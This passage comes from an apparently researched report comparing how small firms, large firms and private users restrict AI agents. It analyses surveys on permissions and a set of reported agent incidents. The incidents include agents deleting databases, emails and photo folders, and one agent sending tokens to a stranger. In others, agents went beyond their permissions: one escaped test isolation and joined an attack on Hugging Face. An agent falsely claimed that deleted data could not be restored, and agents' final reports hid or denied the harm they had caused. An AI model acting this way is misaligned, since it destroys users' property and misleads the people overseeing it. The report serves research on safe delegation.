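Such a comparison would still have limits. Our World in Data points out that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Most of the people who work alone are also professionals with clients rather than hobbyists, such as a freelance programmer who maintains a hospital's booking system. The comparison would measure how many people in each group use agents, but comparing how careful they are would require a separate question about permissions.

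### Private users

Private use of AI, which includes use by hobbyists, is very common. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), the share of US adults using generative AI outside work rose from 36% in August 2024 to 50% in November 2025. Over the same period, the share of workers using it at work rose from 33% to 41%.

The share of US adults who use AI on at least six days a week also rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months*. The research organisation Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran the polls, drawing people at random from US addresses, which avoids some of the self-selection in Stack Overflow's surveys.

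Most of this AI use is unlikely to involve agents. In the March poll of 2,021 people (Epoch AI, 2026), roughly half had used an AI service in the past week. Looking up information or getting recommendations was among the most common things those users had ever done with AI, at 80%, while 44% had created or edited images and 37% had done technical work (Ipsos, 2026). Technical work included mathematics and data analysis as well as programming, so checking a child's algebra homework would count.

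These figures imply that about 19% of all respondents had used AI recently and had tried it for something technical (51% × 37%). The share running a coding agent at home must be much smaller. But personal agents such as OpenClaw can handle email and shopping, so people who never program could be using agents too.

In July 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos ran a second poll, which covered delegation but surveyed only employed adults, about 1,100 of them. Epoch AI summarised the result as one in five workers delegating work to AI. According to Ipsos, respondents were asked which tasks they gave to AI rather than to another person. That would include having a chatbot summarise a report instead of asking a colleague, even if the AI had access to nothing except the report.

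The poll nevertheless suggests that handing work to AI is an ordinary habit among employees, not just among enthusiasts at home. It covers only what employed people do for work, so it leaves out their private projects and people without jobs, such as most students and retired people. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) tracks use at home and at work, so it would be a good place to add a question about what private users let their agents do.

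There doesn't seem to be a reliable estimate yet of how many people run agents for personal use. The US has roughly 270 million adults, so if 1% of them ran a personal agent, there would be 2.7 million users, far more than the number of large American companies. At 0.1% the total would be 270,000, and at 5% it would be 13.5 million. Any claim about what proportion of reckless users are hobbyists depends heavily on which of these figures is closest, and the surveys don't settle that.

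### Many small users and a few large ones

Most reckless users of AI agents may be small firms simply because most users are small firms. Among 1,000 typical US firms, about 190 with fewer than 100 employees would be users, compared with about 3 with 250 or more. These estimates use the Census Bureau's spring 2026 figures for AI as a stand-in for agents.

Even if every one of those large firms were reckless, it would take only 2% of the 190 small firms, or almost four, for reckless small firms to outnumber them. Adding private users would tilt the count further towards small users. By head count, most reckless users are therefore very likely to be small, but that would be true even if small users were far more careful than large ones.

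AI use in general is an imperfect stand-in for agent use. If large firms' lead is bigger in agents than in AI generally, there would be fewer small users than estimated. But with three large users, the two groups would be equal in number only if 3 of the 976 small firms, about 0.3%, used agents. That is hard to believe when so many developers use agents at work.

Large organisations may well delegate the most work to agents. They employ most of the people at AI-using firms and are more likely to have moved agents beyond trials. However, headcount is a crude guide to how much agents do. Two-thirds of executives in the study by Yotzov and colleagues regularly used AI, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week. A freelancer who keeps several agents running all day could delegate more work than a whole department of occasional users.

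The surveys also don't show which organisations give each agent the most freedom. Researchers would need to ask organisations of each size what their agents can access and which actions need approval, and preferably check the answers against the agents' settings. Large organisations could have more agents with narrower permissions for each, or they could be giving thousands of agents the same broad access.

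## Whether larger organisations restrict their agents more

Hardly anyone has asked organisations of different sizes the same questions about what their agents may do. Companies that sell AI or security products paid for nearly all the surveys on the subject, and most of these surveys cover only large organisations. The few comparisons by size suggest that larger organisations have more rules and controls. But many large organisations say they give their agents broad access that nobody has checked.

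### Comparisons by size

The only direct comparison of agents' permissions is two years old. LangChain, which makes tools for building and monitoring agents, surveyed more than 1,300 professionals for its *State of AI Agents* (2024). Very few respondents let agents read, write and delete freely. Organisations with at least 2,000 employees relied heavily on read-only access, while those with fewer than 100 focused on tracing (recording each step an agent takes).

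Read-only access stops an agent from deleting a customer database, whereas tracing only lets the owner find out afterwards how the agent deleted it. If small companies used tracing instead of restrictions, they were taking more risk, but they may have used both. LangChain published no percentages for its comparison of small and larger companies, and its account of the small ones draws partly on its own conversations with them.

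The difference may not have lasted, either. The most common use of agents in 2024 was research and summarising, at 58%, and an agent can do that with read-only access. A coding agent that can't change files is of little use, so a large firm that adopts one has to relax some of its earlier restrictions.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a similar survey run in November and December 2025 with 1,340 responses, gives no figures by company size on read-only access or approval of actions. It reports that 59.8% used human review, but this refers to people judging the quality of an agent's output, not approving its actions. Among respondents at organisations with at least 2,000 employees, 24.9% (about 60 of 240) named security as an obstacle to putting agents into use, making it their second-largest concern after quality. Concern about security does not show that these organisations restrict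 their agents, and the largest organisations were more likely than the smallest to have agents in use.

Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 technical leaders in the US, describes larger organisations as moving "more cautiously" because of longer evaluations and stricter governance. But the survey results break down adoption by organisation size, not oversight. Overall, 42% of organisations trusted coding agents to lead development work under human oversight, and the report doesn't break this figure down by size.

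The evidence on computer security in general is better. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) is an official survey of UK organisations, commissioned by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office. Its sample of 2,112 businesses includes more than 1,100 with fewer than ten employees.

| Share of UK businesses that | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
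|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a formal policy on security risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Trained staff in security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Reviewed the risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Identified a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

Large businesses were also more likely to limit administrator rights to specific people (96%, compared with 73% of all businesses). An agent running under an ordinary account can't make changes reserved for administrators. But a company of two people who both run everything may have nobody to exclude from those rights.

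The last row of the table shows that large businesses reported more breaches despite having more safeguards. They have more staff for criminals to send fraudulent emails to, and DSIT and the Home Office suggest that small businesses may fail to notice some attacks. Judging carefulness by reported breaches would therefore reverse the ranking given by policies and training. Many surveys about agents have the same problem because they rely on reported incidents.

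In the DSIT and Home Office survey, 24% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI had security practices for managing its risks, and 31% had no plans to introduce any. The report doesn't split these figures by business size.

Regulation may explain part of any difference between large and small organisations. According to Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add oversight features such as approvals, compared with 16% of unregulated ones. An organisation may plan to add such features because it has too few, so these figures don't show that the regulated enterprises were already more careful. If regulation matters more than size, a three-person investment adviser might supervise agents more closely than a large furniture retailer.

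Larger organisations can also spend more. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reports that many of them plan to invest much more than $1 million a year in responsible AI, and that organisations that invest more score higher on how well they manage AI. But larger organisations also have more agents to manage, so they may spend less on each one. For example, a firm that spends ten times as much as its rival but runs 50 times as many agents spends a fifth as much per agent.

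### What large organisations say about their agents

Large organisations tend to be confident about their agents' access, but many have not restricted it. For Cequence, which sells security for AI agents and online services, the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. While 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% said they gave agents least-privilege access, so at least 61% were confident without reporting that they applied least privilege.

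The contradiction is somewhat weaker than it looks. Mascellino (2026) explains in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* that the 94% includes people who were only "somewhat" confident. Some of the organisations that didn't apply least privilege also review their agents' permissions periodically, while others never do. A company that removes unneeded permissions every month is much safer than one that set them a year ago and forgot about them.

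Only 34% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it tried to act. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds during the Christmas rush and gives it a different job in January. If nobody changes its permissions, it can still issue refunds in June. A check before each action could stop this if its rules were up to date.

A survey by Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365, found a similar mix of confidence and missing controls. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) describes the survey, which covered 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with at least 500 employees. Of these, 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach, but only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access. Before deploying AI tools such as Microsoft's Copilot,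 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions. The other 57% includes organisations that did a partial review, so the article's title exaggerates in saying that most skipped one.

Many organisations are also dropping approvals. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published on 22 October. 70% said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. At least 21% must therefore have dropped some approvals without being able to audit everything (70% + 51% − 100%).

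The 70% measures a change, though, and is little guide to how much freedom agents now have. It would include a company that stopped requiring approval for meeting invitations as well as one that stopped requiring it for bank transfers. A company that had never required approval for anything could truthfully answer no. It is more worrying that roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system with nobody checking its work.

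When respondents named their two main controls for AI, a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, the lowest share for any control. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software for containing security breaches, explains that it is hard to know in advance what a new agent will need, and restrictions might stop it from being useful. He says organisations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, but rarely do. Hobbyists could easily put off restrictions in the same way.

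Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes". The alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 445 IT and security professionals at organisations of various sizes in September and November 2025. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

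The Cloud Security Alliance press release *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) also reports that 8% said scope violations never happen. The remaining 39% must have given some other answer, such as "rarely", "often" or "don't know". Zenity's chief executive nevertheless calls them "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who didn't answer "never".

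It is also unclear what exceeding intended permissions means. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the team's documents, and it opens a salary file that the employee's account can open. Nobody intended this, but the agent hasn't bypassed any restriction, because the organisation granted more access than it meant to. An agent that got around a working restriction would be a different and more alarming problem, and the 53% could include both kinds of case.

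EMA's figures have a similar weakness. Mascellino reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations EMA surveyed. The 65% appears to add the 29% that suffered a measurable impact to the 36% that caught the problem before it did material harm.

Estimates of how many organisations let agents work alone vary enormously:

- Fortune (2025) describes a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, which sells software for connecting business systems. Only 6% fully trusted agents with essential processes from start to finish, and 43% trusted them only with routine tasks.
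- Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports that 15% of 518 executives said their company gave AI full autonomy. The automation company Zapier paid for the survey, which covered US companies with at least 100 employees and a formal AI policy.
- Channel Insider's *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* gives 59.5% as the share of organisations that already run agents autonomously in production. The figure comes from a survey of 200 senior leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, for the cloud consultancy Caylent.

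These results can all be true. A company that lets one agent sort customer complaints unsupervised is running an agent autonomously, but it may not trust agents with its essential processes or give AI full autonomy in general.

Full autonomy isn't necessarily reckless, and neither is selective oversight. In Zapier's survey, another 30% of executives said that people step in only for high-stakes actions. Gillespie's title adds them to the 15% with no oversight at all, but focusing human attention on the actions that could do most damage is roughly what proportionate delegation requires. In the same survey, 52% of companies decided when to require approval partly by whether an action could be undone, which is a sensible test.

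Opinions can also change quickly, at least in small surveys. PYMNTS (2026) reports that the share of chief product officers at large firms who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. These percentages are consistent with 60 respondents in each survey, of whom 59 refused in August and 38 in November. A fall that large is unlikely to be due to chance if the two groups were similar, but it is weak evidence of what the firms allowed their agents to do.

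### How agents inherit broad access

Much of the access that agents have was never a deliberate decision by anyone. It can build up like this:

1. A company gives a new sales manager the same permissions as the rest of the department, so that missing access never holds up her work.
2. She moves to another team and receives its permissions too. Nobody removes the old ones.
3. She connects an agent to her account to help with her reports.
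4. The agent can now do everything that she can do, including deleting sales records that she hasn't looked at for two years.

Every step seems reasonable, and no manager ever decided that an agent should be able to delete the sales records.

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) shows how much access could pass to agents in this way. Oso, which sells software for controlling permissions, examined 2.4 million users of business applications over 90 days. These users held 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each, and did not use 96% of them. More than a third held permissions that could cause irreversible damage.

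Oso defines a permission as the ability to take one kind of action on one kind of item. A manager who can edit all 500 of a company's sales records but edits only one has fully used that permission. The 96% therefore refers to kinds of action that people never took, such as deleting projects or exporting customer data.

Unused permissions do little harm while a person holds them, because most people don't know all the permissions they have and have no reason to try them. An agent may explore more of what it can do, and it works much faster. Oso gives the example of an engineer who asks an agent to help organise tasks. If the agent has a typical engineer's permissions, it can also delete every project in the system.

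Some unused permissions may be necessary. An accountant who closes the books once a year might not use the permission to do so in a given 90 days but would still need it. Even if half of the unused permissions were necessary at some point, 48% of all permissions would be unnecessary. Oso's "users" also include some automated services and agents, and the report doesn't compare large and small companies.

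An agent can inherit more access in a large organisation. In Syskit's survey, 41% of organisations left some sites on SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, open to all staff. Suppose one in five employees connects an agent. At a company with five employees, one agent can reach those files. At a company with 5,000, a thousand agents can, and an attacker needs to trick only one of them to get the files.

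But an agent at a small firm may reach a larger fraction of the firm's data and accounts. If the owner of a five-person business connects an agent to the account that holds its bank details, customer records and email, the agent can probably damage the whole business. A junior bank employee's agent should be able to reach only a small part of the bank, though the bank's agents could still expose far more in total than the small firm's agent.

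Few organisations say they let agents inherit access. In Syskit's survey, 9% let an agent take on the full permissions of whoever deployed it, and in EMA's, 3% said that agents shared or inherited credentials from other accounts. Respondents may not know, since 47% in EMA's survey had no reliable list of their agents. Giving an agent its own account makes its actions easier to trace but doesn't limit what it can do, because an administrator can give that account permissions as broad as any employee's.

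About 30% of the agent pilots at the organisations EMA surveyed had been paused indefinitely or discontinued, but many of those agents still had working credentials. An attacker who found those credentials could therefore put a company at risk even after it had stopped using the agent.

Employees granted some of this access without approval. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 52% of 492 office workers said they had used AI tools at work that their employer hadn't approved.

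### Whether broad access causes incidents

Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) offers the most striking evidence that restricting access works. Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, hired a research firm to interview 205 security leaders by telephone in December 2025, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. Among organisations with "over-privileged" AI systems, 76% had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those with "least privileged" systems.

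The 4.5-fold difference is in the share of organisations with at least one incident (76 ÷ 17), so an organisation with 20 incidents counts the same as an organisation with one. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* incorrectly describes it as 4.5 times as many incidents.

Teleport seems to have classed organisations as over-privileged if their AI systems had more access than a person doing the same job would get. Overall, 59% of organisations had experienced or suspected an incident. For rates of 76% and 17% to average out at 59%, about 71% of the organisations must have been in the over-privileged group, which is close to the 70% who said their AI systems had more access than a person would. If those are the same organisations, the "least privileged" group mostly gave AI the same access as a person, or less. Since people often have far more access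 than they use, many of these systems may not have had least privilege in the strict sense.

On this estimate, the least privileged group contained only about 60 organisations, of which about ten reported an incident, so the true rate for similar organisations could plausibly be from 9% to 28%. Even so, the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

The gap that Teleport found could still have causes other than access, such as how much an organisation uses AI. Suppose every agent has a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, whatever its permissions. An organisation with 70 agents would have a 76% chance of at least one incident (1 − 0.98⁷⁰), and one with nine agents would have a 17% chance (1 − 0.98⁹). If heavy users also tend to grant broader access, the survey would show the same gap even though restricting access would not prevent any incidents.

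In financial services, 84% of organisations reported an actual or suspected incident, compared with 36% in media and entertainment. Teleport thinks financial firms are probably further ahead in using AI, rather than less secure. The same could be true of organisations with over-privileged systems.

Teleport also found that 72% of organisations that were confident in their AI deployment reported an actual or suspected incident, compared with 33% of the others. This correlation doesn't show that confidence causes incidents. It seems more likely that heavy users of AI are both more confident and more exposed, or that organisations that use it less fail to notice incidents.

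An incident can also affect how people answer the question about access. A security leader whose agent has just deleted a database will probably check its permissions and decide they were too broad, while one whose identical agent has caused no trouble may never have checked. The same person also gave both answers in the same interview, and 24% of the organisations had only a suspected incident. A generally worried respondent might therefore report both excessive access and an incident.

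Closer supervision can also make an organisation appear to have more problems with AI. In Zapier's survey, 49% of executives whose companies had experienced AI-related problems said there was too much oversight of AI, compared with 9% of those whose companies hadn't. Gillespie suggests that companies that watch AI closely may be more likely to notice when it goes wrong.

Least privilege very probably reduces the damage, because an agent that can't reach a database can't delete it. But the survey can't show how much of the gap between 17% and 76% comes from differences in access. A company could find out by giving similar teams the same agents, randomly assigning some teams narrower permissions, and counting incidents while monitoring every team the same way.

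### How far to trust sponsored surveys

The companies that paid for most of these surveys sell remedies for the problems they report, and they can present almost any answer as a problem. Oso cites a finding by the security company CyberArk that 45% of enterprises apply the same privileged access controls to agents as to people, and says this increases the risk. Okta, which sells account and access management software, reports that only 34% always apply the same security controls to agents as to people, and presents this as a dangerous double standard.

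Oso and Okta may both have a point, since an agent shouldn't inherit all of a person's access and should face checks at least as strict as a person's. But Oso would worry if an organisation treated agents and people alike, and Okta would worry if it treated them differently.

Zapier and Workato sell automation, so unlike sponsors that benefit from alarm, they gain if customers believe that agents can safely do more. Gillespie writes that the companies approving every feasible action "aren't getting better output" than those that step in only for high-stakes work, but the published survey results don't compare the quality of the two groups' output.

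The answers also depend on who gives them. In Okta's survey, 95% of executives were confident that their organisation could detect AI acting outside its intended scope. Among the IT and security professionals in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 16% had high confidence in their ability to detect agent-specific threats, and 44% had little or none. The questions differ, but security staff also see more of what goes wrong, and they may benefit from a larger security budget. Neither group necessarily knows which permissions each agent has. Usage logs from coding agents avoid this problem but usually don't show the size of the user's employer.

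Press coverage can add further errors. Teleport found that 43% of organisations had no formal controls on AI, made up of 21% with no controls at all and 22% with only informal guidelines. InfoQ reported the 21% as "a further 21%" on top of the 43%, which would wrongly put the total at 64%.

Independent researchers have mostly studied other questions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams, at companies ranging from startups to major technology firms. It covered what the agents do, how teams build and evaluate them, and what makes deployment difficult. A similar study could compare agents' permissions at companies of different sizes.

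Despite these problems, the surveys give good reason to doubt that large organisations always restrict their agents adequately. Respondents had some reason to exaggerate how careful they were, because it is embarrassing to admit that your agents have more access than they need. Yet two-thirds of the organisations in EMA's survey, all with at least 1,000 employees, said they didn't apply least privilege. Even if half of those had in fact limited their agents' access adequately, a third of the sample would not have.

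The surveys don't show that large firms are less careful than small ones. EMA's covers only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, Syskit's and Teleport's start at 500, and Zapier's starts at 100. None includes hobbyists. EMA's 33% also can't be compared with the UK survey's 24%, because EMA's figure is about agents' permissions, while the UK figure is the share of businesses using, adopting or considering AI that had any security practices for managing its risks.

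Hobbyists might well do worse on the same question. Few who run OpenClaw, for example, are likely to give it a separate account with narrower permissions. If only 5% of hobbyists applied least privilege, large organisations would be more than six times as likely to do so. But a hobbyist's agent would usually have less to expose.

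## Whose agents have caused reported damage

Surveys record what organisations say their agents are allowed to do. The eight cases in this table are accidents, none involving an attacker, and they show what some agents did with their access and how much their principals stood to lose.

| Type of principal | Principal | The agent's access | Harm | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private user | Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta (February 2026) | Her email | Deleted emails | Unclear |
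| Private user | An OpenAI employee (February 2026) | A cryptocurrency wallet | Tokens worth $250,000 to $442,000 sent to a stranger | Unclear |
| Private user | Nick Davidov (2026) | His wife's computer | A deleted folder of her photographs | Unclear |
| Private user | A law professor (autumn 2026) | Teaching files | A deleted syllabus and a year of lecture notes | Unclear |
| Small firm | SaaStr (July 2025) | A live database | Deleted records on more than 1,200 executives | Yes |
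| Small firm | PocketOS (April 2026) | A token with full permissions | A deleted customer database | Yes |
| Large firm | Amazon (December 2025) | An engineer's permissions | A 13-hour outage of one service, though Amazon denies that AI caused it | Yes |
| Large firm | Meta (March 2026) | An internal forum | Sensitive data open to unauthorised staff for nearly two hours | Access closed |

### Private users

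Yue, Meta's director of alignment, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home and connected it to her email. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and told it to ask for confirmation before acting. The agent started deleting messages in her real inbox, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. She called this a "rookie mistake".

Yue's real inbox was probably too large for the agent's context window (the text a model can work with at once), according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. When the window filled, OpenClaw compressed the earlier text, and the instruction to ask first disappeared. Yue had taken some care, but her main safeguard was an instruction that the software could drop. An account that could read email but not delete it would have protected her better.

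Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman says the entire inbox was lost, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 200 emails were deleted.

Yue works for Meta, one of the world's richest companies, but the agent was acting for her as a private user. Her job gave her expertise, but it didn't give the agent access to Meta's money or systems. A researcher who sorted incidents by employer would count this one against a large firm, although the damage was what we would expect from a hobbyist's agent.

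The cryptocurrency case differs from the others because the sum was large. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that sent about $441,000 in tokens to a stranger after confusing the units. Cointelegraph, which they cite, identifies the agent's owner as an OpenAI employee and gives a similar figure, while CoinDesk reported $250,000. The tokens were a memecoin, and selling so many at once might have made the price collapse. But even $250,000 is far more than a private user could hand over if the reassurance were correct. A limit of $100 per transfer would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

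Most of the other private cases involve files. Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday computer work, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted a folder containing all the photographs from her camera. Vanlightly describes a man who was trying out Google's Gemini CLI when it deleted his files.

Similar accidents continued in the autumn of 2026. Claude deleted a law professor's entire syllabus after being asked only to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. That task doesn't require permission to delete anything. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At that rate, about 470 files a second, a user who stopped it after five seconds would have lost more than 2,000.

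### Small firms

Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the app's database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to alter the live system. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

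Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. The agent's development work used the same database as the live site, so the dangerous access came from the way the product was set up. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. Another user might have believed the agent and lost the data.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database could explain the accident. They built two imitations of the project, one in which routine software tests ran on the live data and one in which the tests used a temporary database. Agents built on current models wiped the live records in about half of attempts with the first version and in none of 15 attempts with the second.

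They rebuilt 95 other incidents in similar ways. Across all their replications, differences between the situations explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, and differences between the models explained 2%. This suggests that a hazard such as a shared database would endanger a bank's data as well as a hobbyist's. But the experiments don't show whether a bank or a hobbyist is more likely to have such a hazard.

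PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar accident in April 2026. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes it:

1. An agent from the company Cursor was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details didn't work.
2. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
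3. The volume held the live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS could see.
4. PocketOS lost three months of reservations, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.
5. Jeremy Crane, the founder, reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, whose team restored the data within 30 minutes from separate disaster backups.

Crane complained that the deletion had required no confirmation. Cooper said the customer's agent had a token with full permissions and had used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Both can be right, since either a narrower token or a delay would have prevented the loss. Railway has since added the delay.

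Crane said he thought the company was protected, so he may not have known how much the token allowed. PocketOS was a small business, but other businesses depended on its database, so a rental company could have lost its bookings without ever using an agent.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July a developer's agent mistook a live database for a test one and deleted it, and that backups restored only part of the data.

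### Large firms

Amazon's outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows cloud customers their spending, in one region of mainland China. Unnamed employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. According to The Verge's account, in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7105* (2026), two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected because of a human error.

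Amazon blames the outage on "misconfigured access controls" and says that any developer tool could have caused it. According to The Decoder, the company also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The two sides disagree about whether to blame the AI, but agree that the engineer had too much access. The access matters more to the question of who delegates carelessly. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it didn't always require such review before.

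An engineer at Meta used an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer on the company forum without permission, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. An employee followed the advice, which exposed company and user data to staff who shouldn't have had access. Meta gave the incident its second-highest security rating.

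Meta told The Guardian (2026) that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could also have given bad advice. The second point is fair. The agent only posted a message and an employee made the dangerous change, so this case is weaker evidence about permissions than the others.

An alleged accident in October is weaker evidence still. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had given an agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show. The broadcaster, TV4, postponed the premiere from November to the following year. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes TV4's programme director, who blamed the "human factor" and "not AI". She said the main problem was a failed backup and that the raw footage had survived. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident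 records against more detailed sources, and this was one of only two that the sources contradicted.

### Near-misses at Anthropic

Anthropic describes three actions by Claude that auto mode blocked inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs that run together on a cluster of computers). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of AI chips in the middle of training jobs.
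- When a user asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

These actions caused no damage, and Anthropic chose the examples to promote auto mode, but they still show how much an agent can access at a well-funded firm. The automated reviewer was evidently a useful safeguard, although it missed some dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

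### Agents that went beyond their access

Some of the most serious incidents at large firms don't fit the table, because the agents went beyond the access they were given. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but some found a way to communicate through an internal service. According to Wang and colleagues, about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the agents had reached internal datasets and login credentials and moved into several of its computer clusters over a weekend.

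No human attacker directed the agents. OpenAI's resources made a failure on this scale possible, and another company suffered the damage.

In September, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. When Wang and colleagues recreated this incident, agents used a login saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 attempts. Private users and large firms both have saved logins, and may not think of them as access they have given to an agent.

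### How incident databases classify cases

Several groups have collected hundreds of incidents, but none of those described here has published a count by the size of the principal. The closest is the AI Incident Database, which names the organisations that developed and deployed each system and those it harmed. Its *Incident 1442* (2026), for example, lists Amazon Web Services as the developer and deployer of Kiro, and the company's customers as the harmed party. Researchers could look up the size of each named company, but it would be harder to find out what resources a named private person has.

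Of the 199 eligible incidents that Wang and colleagues classified, 72 caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, and 62 of those had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm (32 cases). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test one (23 cases), and taking a major step without a check that a human process would have required (21 cases).

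The setting in which an agent was used doesn't reveal the size of its user. Of the 199 incidents, 17 involve enterprise agents and 15 involve personal assistants, but another 67 involve coding agents, which both firms and private users use. Yue's agent was a personal assistant, while the agents at SaaStr and PocketOS wrote code.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press. A second person checked every record. The records include 92 failures without an attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm. Some of these involve robots and other machines that don't use generative AI.

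Kumar and colleagues counted 38 failures in which a generative system itself acted and no attacker was involved. The agent was working partly or fully on its own in 33 of these, and needed approval for an important action in only one. This fits the idea that approval prevents accidents, but if a person approves a disastrous command, reporters may call it a human mistake and never mention the agent. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against treating any of their counts as failure rates.

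*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) narrows 3,754 records from two public databases to 695 failures in which agents harmed or let down the people using or encountering them. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, covers more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Cyera found 344 verified cases "relevant" to enterprises, of which 188 had no attacker. That criterion would presumably exclude a private user's lost photographs, so the 188 cases can't show that companies have more accidents than hobbyists.

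### Why the counts can't give a rate

The number of reported accidents in a group depends on three things:

reported accidents = number of principals × share that have an accident × share of accidents that become public

Databases count only the reported accidents in each group. To calculate the share of users in a group who have an accident, researchers would also need to know how many people in that group run agents and how often their accidents become public. This calculation assumes that no user has more than one accident.

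Suppose a database lists ten accidents among 1,000,000 hobbyists and ten among 10,000 firms. If one in 50 of the firms' accidents becomes public, there were really 500, and 5% of firms had one. The hobbyists' rate depends on a figure that nobody knows:

| Hobbyist accidents that become public | Actual hobbyist accidents | Share of hobbyists with an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
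| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

Hobbyists have accidents twice as often as firms in the first row and a fifth as often in the second, but the published list is the same in both.

Private losses usually become public only if the owner posts about them and other people take an interest. Yue and Davidov both described their accidents on X, and Yue's work on AI safety made hers a good story for journalists. A reporter would be unlikely to hear about a retired teacher who lost ten years of family photographs. The known private cases therefore probably overrepresent people with unusual jobs, large audiences or large losses.

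The owner may not find out either. Wang and colleagues examined the final messages that agents sent after causing harm in tests. These messages omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. A large firm may discover the damage from its logs or from complaints, while a hobbyist may notice a missing folder a year later and never connect it with the agent.

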